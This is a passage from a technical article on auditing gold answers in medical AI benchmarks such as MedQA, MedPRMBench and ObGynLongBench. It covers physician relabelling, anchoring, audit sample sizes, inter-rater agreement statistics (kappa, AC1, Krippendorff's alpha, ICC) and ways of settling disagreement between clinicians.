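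Much of this movement was probably legitimate correction. The physicians were generalists who spent about four minutes on each question, across many specialties, and Saab and colleagues neither told them to use reference material nor checked whether they did. It is also easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. The physicians were selective, too. The reveal closed 55% of the gap between the initial overlap and complete agreement on questions where Med-Gemini matched the gold answer, but only 29% on questions where it had chosen a different answer. If the physicians had simply deferred to whatever they were shown, the two figures should have been closer.

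Anchoring could still account for part of the change. The study had no comparison group to distinguish physicians who gave up a sound objection from those who realised their mistake. To separate the two, researchers could show some physicians a false gold answer and count how many adopt it, or ask some to reconsider without showing them anything.

The 2.9% counts only the objections physicians still held after seeing the gold answer, so it would be too low if seeing that answer anchored them. Counting every initial mismatch as a wrong gold answer would be much worse, because it would include questions a generalist missed after forgetting the material. It would be sensible to publish the physicians' answers from both before and after they saw the gold answer, and to have specialists with references examine the questions on which physicians changed their minds.

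#### The effect on the model's score

Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the full test set. Removing faulty questions by unanimous vote raised this to 91.8%. Removing them by majority vote raised it to 92.9%, but discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. Removing questions with wrong gold answers had the largest effect, while removing questions that lacked information or were ambiguous did not change accuracy significantly.

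Med-Gemini had about 113 mismatches, and about 97 remained after the unanimous filter and roughly 70 after the majority filter. Mismatches were more common among the flagged questions than among the rest, but most of the 113 were probably model errors.

That conclusion does not carry over to current models, since Med-Gemini was superseded long ago. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.3% on 300 MedQA questions. A model with that score on the whole test set would differ from the recorded answer on only 4.7% of the questions. If 7.4% of the questions really are defective, the model must give the recorded answer to some of them, amounting to at least 2.7% of the whole test set. It could do so by making an informed guess, remembering the question or sharing the mistake.

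The physicians may also have rejected some correct gold answers. They judged the gold answer wrong for 2.9% of the questions, or about 37, but Nananukul and Kejriwal found only 12 questions in the entire test set that all twelve of their models missed. For at least 25 of the 37, then, at least one model chose the answer that the physicians had rejected. Later audits of MedQA have to determine whether the physicians or the gold answers were right.

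### An annotator followed by a checker

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a checker for *MedPRMBench*, where independent answers would be hard to compare. The benchmark tests whether a model can find the faulty steps in a chain of medical reasoning. In one example, the chain includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis, so checking only the final answer would miss the error.

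Language models inserted errors into the chains of reasoning, and a program proposed which steps to label as wrong. One physician then judged the reasoning and the proposed labels and corrected them, and a different physician checked the result in 98.6% of the records. In all, 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidate questions.

To measure how consistent the first stage was, Zheng and colleagues gave 1,000 of the candidates to two physicians who did not see each other's work. The two gave the same label to 84.7% of the 5,763 reasoning steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.691, where 1 is perfect agreement.

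Those physicians could not see each other's answers, but both saw the same proposed labels. If both accepted a faulty proposal without much thought, they would be recorded as agreeing perfectly. The kappa is therefore best read as a measure of how consistently two people reviewed the same draft. Two physicians marking errors in an unlabelled chain would probably have agreed less. The kappa also doesn't measure how well the checkers did, because Zheng and colleagues calculated it from the answers given before the check.

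After the check, a physician's correction entered the benchmark only if at least two of three language models supported it. The researchers excluded 1,600 candidates whose corrections failed this vote. This rule removes careless corrections, but it also removes cases where the physician was right and the models were wrong, which are the cases that most justify paying physicians.

The review still seems to have been worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues trained the same model with and without physician-reviewed labels. The reviewed labels raised the share of faulty steps it found by 6.55 percentage points and cut the share of sound chains it wrongly flagged from 5.6% to 2.1%. The test labels had gone through the same review, so part of the gain may come from the model learning patterns specific to that review. The public files include the first annotations, the checkers' decisions and the models'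 votes, so outsiders can work out how often a checker overruled an annotator.

### Warning clinicians about the displayed answer

If anchoring depends on trust, a warning might weaken it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *FindTheFlaws*, although they did not set out to test this. They assembled 319 MedQA questions, 80% of which GPT-4 had answered incorrectly according to the gold answers. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed GPT-4's long written answer. The clinicians could search online but did not see the gold answer, so the answer they were shown was usually wrong.

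The researchers called a question "reliable" if at least one of the two clinicians chose the gold answer, and 222 of the 319 questions qualified. The label is weak evidence about the question, since a question can qualify because one clinician shares the exam writer's mistake. For the 97 that did not qualify, the clinicians may have been wrong, the gold answer may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ, as most of the clinicians worked in the UK.

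For the first 149 questions, the clinicians did not know that the set was hard for the model. Before the remaining 170, the researchers told them that the model got only 20% right. The share of reliable questions rose from 63.1% to 75.3%.

The order was not random, so the warning may not be the cause. The same person, a medical resident, was the first clinician for every question, and nine others took turns as the second. Only the resident's answers shifted:

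| | First 149 questions | Last 170 questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resident agreed with GPT-4 | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Resident agreed with the gold answer | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| Second clinician agreed with GPT-4 | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| Second clinician agreed with the gold answer | 53.7% | 54.1% |

The second clinicians' steady results suggest that the later questions were not much easier. But the resident had already worked through 149 questions by then and could have improved with practice. The warning may also have helped the resident without improving their understanding of the cases, because anyone who learns that the displayed answer is wrong four times out of five can do better by avoiding it.

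The model's answer seems to have been misleading both clinicians on the same questions. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the gold answer on 25.2% of the first 149 questions (0.544 × 0.463), but both missed it on 36.9%. For the last 170, the expected figure is 19.5% and the actual one 24.7%, so the excess fell by more than half. Difficult questions and wrong gold answers also produce shared misses, which probably explains part of the excess in both groups. Both groups of questions are also small.

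A stronger study would randomly assign the warning by question or by clinician. Until someone runs one, hiding the answer is safer than warning clinicians about it.

### How many items to audit

A team that cannot review every gold answer can review a random sample. The sample has to be random because a set chosen for difficulty, like the one in FindTheFlaws, is good for finding defects but cannot show how common they are.

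Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, built 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the records of 976 pregnancies, with gold answers based on rules from textbooks and guidelines. They gave 100 randomly chosen questions to three resident physicians in obstetrics and gynaecology who had not helped to build the benchmark. Each resident saw the question, the gold answer and the patient's record up to that point, and separately rated the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. At least two of the three rated 96 answers correct, 1 incorrect and 2 uncertain. All three gave different ratings to the remaining answer, which the researchers counted as uncertain.

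From this, Xiang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the benchmark's gold answers are clearly wrong. That is slightly optimistic. The upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for small proportions, is

*U* = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of audited items, *p* is the share found wrong and *z* is 1.96. One error in 100 gives an upper limit of about 5.4%, or roughly 80 of the 1,500 questions. If all three uncertain answers were also wrong, the limit would be about 9.8%, or nearly 150 questions.

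The same formula shows what a larger audit would achieve. The last column assumes three ratings per item at 255 seconds each, the average time in the MedQA relabelling.

| Items audited | Upper limit if 1% are wrong | Upper limit if 4% are wrong | Physician-hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5.4% | 9.8% | 21 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.7% | 43 |
| 500 | 2.3% | 6.1% | 106 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.4% | 213 |

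When an audit finds no errors, the formula reduces to *U* = *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). The upper limit on the error rate is then 3.7% for an audit of 100 items, and lowering it to 1% takes about 380 items. The useful size therefore depends on how the benchmark will be used. An audit of 100 items is enough to tell whether a model that scores 60% is really making many mistakes, but not to separate two models that score 96% and 97%.

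In the ObGynLongBench audit, settling the three uncertain answers would have helped more than adding items. If all three had turned out to be right, the upper limit on the error rate would have stayed at 5.4%. If they stayed uncertain, even an audit of 1,000 items with the same proportions could not rule out an error rate of 5.4%.

The interval accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but it assumes that the residents judged each one correctly. They could see the gold answer, which could have swayed them towards agreeing with it, and a larger sample would not correct for that. The benchmark's other results also give some reason for caution, because the best of 17 models still differed from the gold answer on 20.9% of the questions when Xiang and colleagues supplied only the relevant facts from each record. The models may lack the knowledge, particularly as the commercial ones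 were smaller, cheaper versions, but some questions may also have a second defensible answer that the residents never considered. Having the residents answer the same 100 questions without seeing the gold answers would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

An organiser who has to show reviewers the gold answers can plant some known errors among them. If the reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real ones, and an observed error rate of 3% would suggest a true rate of about 4%. The planted errors need to be as subtle as real ones, or the organiser will overestimate the share of real errors that the reviewers catch.

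### What the work costs

Rechecking MedQA's 1,273 questions with three ratings each, at 255 seconds per rating, takes about 270 physician-hours, or nearly seven working weeks for one person. A large company can afford this, but it is a serious expense for a university group. The estimate excludes recruitment, training and the discussion of disputed items.

Careful work takes much longer. Recchia and colleagues report a median of 29 minutes per question in FindTheFlaws, where clinicians could look things up and had to write a critique. At that pace, three ratings of every MedQA question would take roughly 1,850 hours, close to a full working year. Long records also take more time. The patient histories in ObGynLongBench contain an average of 479 laboratory tests and 25 clinical notes, so the 21 hours in the table for 100 items would certainly be too little for that benchmark.

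A team can save time by having one clinician answer every item blind, which for MedQA would take about 90 hours. Two more clinicians then rate only the items on which the first answer differs from the gold answer or the first clinician reports a fault. If that is about a third of the items, the total is around 150 hours, compared with 270 if all three covered every item, and the team can use some of the savings to pay specialists to look up the hardest cases. However, if the first clinician makes the same mistake as the gold answer, the item passes after a single reading. The team could estimate how often this happens by also sending a random tenth of the matching items to the other two clinicians, which would take another 12 hours or so.

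## Measuring how far clinicians agree

When two clinicians judge the same items, the organisers can calculate how often they agree. If they disagree about an item, either one of them is wrong or the item allows more than one answer, so low agreement casts doubt on the gold answers. The choice of statistic affects how serious the problem looks, because the same 100 pairs of judgements can give an agreement of 0.92, 0.91 or 0.29.

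### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two clinicians give the same answer. Some of this agreement can arise by chance. Two people guessing at random agree, on average, on half of yes-or-no judgements and a quarter of four-option questions. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common than the rest. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement statistics, gives the example of two raters who each label items at random, using one label 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. They agree on 90.5% of items.

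Chance-corrected agreement removes this part. The best-known version is kappa, which comes from Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the raw agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. *pₑ* is calculated by multiplying the rates at which the two clinicians use each category, then adding up the products. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

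Suppose two clinicians audit 100 gold answers and judge each one correct or incorrect.

| | B says correct | B says incorrect | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A says correct | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A says incorrect | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

Two clinicians agree on 92 of 100 answers, so the observed agreement, *pₒ*, is 0.92. Each says "correct" for 94% of the answers. If their judgements were unrelated, both would say "correct" on 88.36% of the answers (0.94 × 0.94) and "incorrect" on 0.36% (0.06 × 0.06). The agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*, is therefore 0.8872, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

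Now suppose about half of the gold answers are wrong. The clinicians agree that 46 are correct and 46 are incorrect, and again split 4 and 4 on the other 8. Raw agreement is still 0.92. But each clinician uses each category half the time, so *pₑ* is only 0.5 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5, or 0.84.

The clinicians disagree about eight answers in both cases. In the first, chance alone would produce nearly 89% agreement, which leaves little room for improvement, and eight disagreements use up most of it. Artstein and Poesio derive a formula that makes the difference easier to see. If both clinicians use the categories equally often,

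κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − δ − ε)

where δ is the share of answers that both call incorrect and ε is half the share on which they disagree. The first fraction is the proportion of one clinician's "incorrect" verdicts that the other shares. In the first audit each clinician rejected six answers but they had only two in common, so the fraction is a third, and subtracting 0.04 gives 0.29. In the second they shared 46 of 50, or 0.92, and subtracting 0.08 gives 0.84. When one category is rare, kappa is therefore mostly a measure of agreement about that category.

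### Gwet's AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a different estimate of chance. In his model, clinicians guess on some items and know the right answer to the others. If at least one of them guesses between two categories, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the ratings are spread, using 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "correct" ratings. This equals 1 when the ratings split evenly and approaches 0 when nearly all of them fall in one category. Multiplying it by one half gives

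*pₑ* = 2π(1 − π)

The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa. In the first audit, *pₑ* is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.1128, and AC1 is 0.8072 / 0.8872, or about 0.91. In the second audit, *pₑ* is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.84, the same as kappa.

If one clinician uses each of the two categories as often as the other does, Gwet's estimate of chance agreement is one minus Cohen's. As the share of answers in one category approaches 100%, Cohen's estimate rises towards 1 and Gwet's falls towards 0. The two statistics therefore differ most when reviewers approve nearly every answer, as they usually do in audits of gold answers such as ObGynLongBench's.

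### Which one to trust when nearly every answer is correct

Two raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa, which Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described as a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*. Gwet gives an example in which two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, and they disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this result absurd and argues that kappa and pi estimate chance agreement badly when a trait is very common or very rare.

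Artstein and Poesio defend low values of this kind. Reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, and if one category is very common, raters can often agree without being able to do so. In Gwet's example, the two raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait. Whether −0.03 is absurd depends on whether their agreement on 118 positives is evidence of skill.

AC1 can be high even when clinicians are guessing. If two clinicians each mark a random 94 of the 100 items as correct without reading them, they will agree on about 89. Their kappa is 0, but their AC1 is about 0.87, close to the 0.91 of the clinicians who did read the items. This happens because Gwet's model assumes that a guess is equally likely to be "correct" or "incorrect", whereas a tired clinician who guesses during an audit is much more likely to approve the answer than to reject it.

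However, kappa does badly in the largest direct test. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often two people agreed on a wrong one. They assumed that lucky agreements on the right answer were equally common, and subtracted both kinds from raw agreement to get the true reliability. Across 384 rating sessions, raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 72% and kappa 31%. On average, raw agreement overestimated true reliability by 13 percentage points, and kappa underestimated it by about 31. In the most lopsided sessions, where 99% of the items belonged to one category, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04.

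This is good evidence that kappa can badly understate how often people agree for sound reasons, but it is weaker evidence about audits. Zhao and colleagues assembled the sessions afterwards from individual ratings, so their raters probably never faced a long run of identical answers that might have tempted them to approve everything. Their measure of reliability also gives full credit for agreement on the common category, though whether such agreement deserves full credit is the question in dispute.

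Applied researchers increasingly favour AC1, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends it in all cases. The choice of statistic can change how strong the agreement appears. In Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, clinicians diagnosed personality disorders in 67 patients, and the same diagnoses gave a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. Gwet, after whom AC1 is named, was one of the researchers.

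The choice of statistic should depend on the audit's purpose, which is to find wrong gold answers. A high AC1 is poor evidence that the reviewers can do this. Kappa comes closer to measuring it, but is very unstable with so few rejected answers. If clinician B changed one verdict in the first audit to join A in rejecting an answer, kappa would rise from 0.29 to 0.42. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of about −0.07 to 0.65 in the first audit, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 in the second.

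When clinicians reject few answers, measuring their agreement reliably takes a large sample. Artstein and Poesio cite a rule from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that each category should be common enough in the sample to yield at least five agreements by chance. If each clinician rejects 6% of answers, chance produces 0.36 shared rejections per 100 items, so the rule requires nearly 1,400 items. Adding suspected errors to the sample reduces the number of items needed, but it also raises kappa, just as it rose from 0.29 to 0.84 above, so the result no longer describes the benchmark as a whole. In either case, the four counts in the table are more informative than any coefficient because they show that each clinician rejected six answers and that both rejected two of the same ones.

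### More raters, ranked categories and numbers

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more raters by counting pairs. If three clinicians split two to one over an answer, one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the agreement for that item is 0.33. In general, if *n* clinicians rate an item and *nₖ* of them choose category *k*, the agreement is

*P* = Σ *nₖ*(*nₖ* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

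Raw agreement is the average of *P* over all items. Fleiss' method calculates chance agreement by pooling everyone's ratings, squaring the overall share of each category and adding up the squares. Artstein and Poesio point out that Fleiss' kappa is therefore an extension of Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, which keeps each rater's rates separate. The difference between pooled and separate rates usually has little effect on the result.

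Some disagreements are worse than others. If the options are low, high and very high risk, choosing "high" instead of "very high" is a smaller mistake than choosing "low". Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that takes this into account:

κ*w* = 1 − Σ *dᵢⱼOᵢⱼ* / Σ *dᵢⱼEᵢⱼ*

*Oᵢⱼ* is the share of items that the first clinician puts in category *i* and the second in category *j*, *Eᵢⱼ* is the share expected by chance, and *dᵢⱼ* is the penalty for that combination. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two categories, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step one. Cicchetti and Fleiss used simulations in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* to show that the method needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of categories.

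Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these statistics. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, α = 1 − *Dₒ*/*Dₑ*. It works with any number of raters and any measure of distance, and it allows missing ratings, so it is useful when each clinician has rated only some of the items. For plain categories it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa, and in the first audit both are 0.29. The same ratings give different values of alpha under different measures of distance, so a paper has to report which measure it used.

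For numbers, such as calculated scores or marks out of 80, researchers normally use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = σ²(items) / [σ²(items) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error)]

This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. Another version, for consistency, leaves out the rater term. If one clinician always scores five points higher than the other, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not. The absolute version is the right one for gold answers, because a score that is five points too high is wrong. The ICC also has a form of the prevalence problem, since the same small disagreements produce a lower value when the items are all alike.

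| Ratings | Raters | Suitable statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories | Two | Cohen's kappa, AC1 |
| Unordered categories | Three or more | Fleiss' kappa, AC1 |
| Ranked categories | Two | Weighted kappa, AC2 |
| Ranked categories | Three or more | Krippendorff's alpha, AC2 |
| Numbers | Two or more | ICC, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Any of these, with gaps | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha |

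AC2 is the weighted form of AC1. Many medical papers describe their coefficients using Landis and Koch's scale, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. They designed the scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying it to AC1, which would make agreement look near-perfect in most audits of gold answers.

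### MedQADE: more agreement but a lower kappa

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, built MedQADE from 3,800 flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five language models wrote a free-text answer to each question. Physicians then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. Ten physicians independently marked answers to the same 200 questions, which gave 45 pairs of physicians. On average, a pair agreed on 84.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.612.

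That level of agreement is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but it falls short of the 0.67 needed for even tentative conclusions under the stricter text-analysis conventions that Artstein and Poesio describe. They call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

The prevalence problem appears when the answers are split by model. The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from the small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, yet kappa was 0.618 for the small model and 0.656 for the large one. Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians could often agree just by marking most of them incorrect. The agreement rates and kappas imply that chance agreement was about 0.71 for the small model and 0.50 for the large one. The small model's six-point lead in raw agreement clearly disappears in kappa, but the reversal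 may be luck because the two kappas' confidence intervals overlap.

Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine. Kappa rose from 0.612 for pairs of physicians to 0.709, because individual quirks have less effect on a majority view. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine language models used as graders, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten physicians. This is slightly lower than the physicians' 0.709, which is the fair comparison because both figures measure agreement with a majority. Comparing the model with the 0.612 for pairs would make it seem to outperform the physicians.

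The agreement figures exclude every answer on which either of the two physicians abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, so the published agreement is probably higher than it would be if abstaining had not been allowed. The physicians agreed far less about how hard the questions were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.208 on a three-level scale. A benchmark that labels questions "easy" or "hard" based on one clinician's judgment therefore mostly records that clinician's opinion.

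### A kappa that depends on one answer

For *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two vascular surgeons separately rated 110 chatbot replies to patients' questions about blood vessel disease and surgery. One scale, from 0 to 2, measured how well a reply followed the guidelines. On that scale, they gave the same score to 98.2% of replies, but weighted kappa was only 0.491, with a confidence interval from about −0.02 to 1.

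These numbers are consistent with both surgeons giving 107 replies the top score, both giving one reply a lower score, and each marking down one reply that the other did not. Chance agreement is then 96.4%, and kappa depends almost entirely on the one reply that both marked down. Kappa would have been about −0.01 if they had disagreed on that reply too, and 1 if they had agreed on the two disputed replies.

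This also explains the interval. Zhong and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping. They drew 110 replies at random from the original 110, allowing repeats, recalculated kappa, and did this 2,000 times. About 37% of such draws miss any given reply. Kappa cannot be above zero in a draw that misses the one reply both surgeons marked down, and it is 1 in a draw that includes that reply but misses the two disputed ones. So the study offers almost no information about whether the surgeons could agree on a poor reply. An anaesthetist later rated 25 of the replies and agreed with the final scores on 24. This 96% agreement was lower than the surgeons', but kappa was higher, at 0.648.

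The surgeons' other ratings were spread more widely and are easier to interpret. On DISCERN, which scores the quality of health information from 16 to 80, the ICC for absolute agreement was 0.94 (interval 0.92 to 0.96).

### How much the choice of clinician matters

Some low agreement reflects real disagreement rather than a statistical effect. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Santos, Duarte and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short cases and had three senior cardiologists classify each patient's cardiovascular risk as low-to-moderate, high or very high under European guidelines. The cardiologists first worked separately and disagreed on three cases, which they settled by discussion. Eight other clinicians (three family doctors, three internal medicine specialists and two cardiologists) then classified the same cases.

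The eight clinicians' quadratic-weighted kappa against the cardiologists' standard ranged from 0.15, barely better than chance, to 0.93, which almost reproduced the standard. With all 240 ratings pooled, kappa was 0.52, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.67. Agreement among the eight, measured by AC2, was 0.44. No clinician was ever wrong by two categories.

Prevalence cannot explain much of this, because the cases were fairly well spread, with 5, 13 and 12 in the three categories. Thirty cases are near the lower limit for weighted kappa, so the extremes of 0.15 and 0.93 are probably exaggerated. Even so, a benchmark's gold answers would have been very different depending on which of these eight supplied them. The disagreement is more striking because 20 of the 30 cases have an answer that can be calculated with SCORE2, the guideline's formula for turning age, blood pressure, cholesterol and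 other values into a ten-year risk. Santos and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than half of clinicians regularly use such calculators, so unaided judgement may account for much of the disagreement.

### What agreement cannot show

Two clinicians who learned the same outdated rule will agree and both be wrong. Suppose that each judges 90% of gold answers correctly. They will agree on 82% of the answers if their mistakes are independent and on 100% if they make the same mistakes, although their accuracy is the same in both cases. The statistics remove agreement due to chance but don't correct for shared mistakes, and Gwet's model assumes that every judgement made without guessing is right.

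Evidence that an answer is right has to come from something other than clinicians' agreement with one another. Santos and colleagues applied the SCORE2 formula to the values that language models had extracted from the 20 cases, and the resulting categories matched the cardiologists' standard with a weighted kappa of 0.85 to 0.90. This match supports the gold answers better than the cardiologists' agreement does, because their shared training and habits do not affect the formula.

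Agreement also means something different before and after clinicians discuss the cases. The three cardiologists agreed on 27 of 30 cases before their discussion and on all 30 afterwards. The second figure reflects the procedure, since they talked until they agreed. Krippendorff's rules, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, therefore allow only independent judgements to be used to measure reliability.

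Showing everyone the same answer can also raise agreement, as it did in Google's relabelling of MedQA, and it may have raised MedPRMBench's kappa. MedQADE's physicians saw the flashcard's own answer beside the models' replies, so their agreement of 0.612 measures how consistently they compared replies with a shared reference, not whether ten physicians would have written the same answer themselves. They would probably have agreed less if they had written their own answers.

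### What a benchmark paper should report

Readers of an agreement figure first need to know whether the clinicians made their judgements before or after seeing the gold answer, and before or after any discussion. If the team measured agreement at several stages, the earliest independent measurement is the most informative. The paper should also report how many clinicians rated each item, their specialties, how many abstained, and whether the team sampled the items at random or chose them for difficulty.

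The next thing to report is the raw counts. For two raters, this means a table like the one for the first audit, and for more raters, the number of items with each split of votes. Readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer, so the dispute over kappa and AC1 matters much less. Zhong and colleagues go further and publish both surgeons' complete scores from before the final ruling.

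Each coefficient needs a confidence interval and an explanation of what the interval covers. Gwet (2008) points out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* that most methods allow for chance in which items were sampled but treat the clinicians as fixed. MedQADE's intervals also treat the clinicians as fixed, so they apply only to its ten physicians. With clinicians as varied as the eight in the cardiovascular study, a different panel could easily produce a result outside the interval.

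The paper could adequately report the first audit as follows. Two clinicians of stated specialties separately judged 100 randomly chosen gold answers before any discussion, and they could see the gold answers while judging. Both accepted 90, both rejected 2, and each rejected 4 that the other accepted. Raw agreement was 0.92 (95% interval 0.85 to 0.96) and kappa was 0.29 (−0.07 to 0.65). The paper should also list the ten answers that at least one clinician rejected, because someone still has to settle them.

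## Resolving disagreement between clinicians

In the earlier example audit of 100 gold answers, two clinicians agreed in rejecting two answers and disagreed about another eight. Those eight need adjudication, the procedure that turns conflicting judgements into one recorded answer. The organisers can count votes, ask a third clinician, have the clinicians discuss the disagreement or drop the item. Each procedure tends to miss different mistakes.

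### Majority and unanimous votes

In a majority vote, several clinicians answer separately and the organisers record the answer that more than half of them chose. If three clinicians are each right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

*M* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three clinicians are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. This can happen when most of the panel learned a rule that has since changed, or when an item depends on a detail that most people overlook. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers label data, cites a warning that majority voting can override valid minority views, which on a medical panel may be those of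 the only specialist.

When a question has more than two possible answers, reviewers may not reach a majority. For *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), three radiologists reviewed 1,378 doubtful labels taken from chest X-ray reports. The majority view decided 21% of the labels. For another 2%, all three gave different answers, and a senior chest radiologist decided.

A unanimity rule can be strict or lenient, depending on what happens when the clinicians split. When Saab and colleagues filtered MedQA by unanimous vote of resampled committees, they kept questions that split the vote. In *MedErrBench* (2026), a test of finding and correcting medical errors, two clinicians reviewed every item, and the team revised it if either objected. To see how much the rule matters, suppose that 50 of 1,000 gold answers are wrong, and that each of three clinicians independently catches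 70% of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10% of the correct ones.

| Rule for rejecting a gold answer | Wrong answers caught (of 50) | Sound answers rejected (of 950) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All three object | 17 | 1 |
| At least two object | 39 | 27 |
| At least one objects | 49 | 257 |

A single objection is a good reason to reread an item, since rereading about 306 items would turn up nearly all the errors, but it is weak grounds for deleting the item.

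Requiring unanimity before accepting an answer can also eliminate almost half of a test set. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), experts were unanimous on 52.5% of the test cases, while at least two-thirds of the experts agreed on 87.9%.

### A third reader who decides

Many teams save money by calling in a third clinician only when the first two disagree. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists separately marked each of 650 chest X-rays, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements.

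On a yes-or-no question, having a third reader settle disagreements between the first two without seeing their answers produces the same result as a majority vote of three. If all three are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the first two agree on 68% of items, so the third has to read only the other 32%. Under either procedure, 89.6% of the final answers are right. A more accurate third reader would raise that figure, but even a perfect one could not raise it above 96%, because the first two are both wrong on 4% of items and the third never sees those.

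Teams usually choose someone senior to break ties. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), a study of a common skin cancer, the dermatologist with more years of experience decided ties. This rule is easy to apply, but experience is only a rough guide to accuracy. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that an adjudicator's ruling is just another expert's opinion, because a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way. They are right, so a benchmark should record an item decided this way as a two-to-one split, however senior the adjudicator.

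A third reader cannot properly settle a disagreement between clinicians who worked from different information. Fytas and colleagues had two radiologists label X-rays without patient history, and had the same two label the written reports without seeing the images. The doctors who wrote the reports knew about the patient's situation, so the two sets of labels often differ for good reasons. Switching between the sets changed the ranking of models, and for some conditions the best model under one set did badly under the other. An adjudicator should therefore check that both clinicians were answering the same question before deciding who was right.

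### Discussion until everyone agrees

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) is the classic comparison of voting with discussion. It concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, which doctors grade from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Three retina specialists graded photographs separately, then went back over every image on which they had disagreed, partly in live sessions, until they all agreed.

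According to the published counts for 1,813 photographs, the consensus reached after discussion differed from a majority vote of the same three people on 113 (6.2%). The consensus grade was more severe for 97 of these. The consensus found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. The vote had found it in 185 of these (88.1%) and had graded 22 of the other 25 as completely healthy. The difference was larger for mild disease, where the vote matched the consensus on only 62 of 125 photographs.

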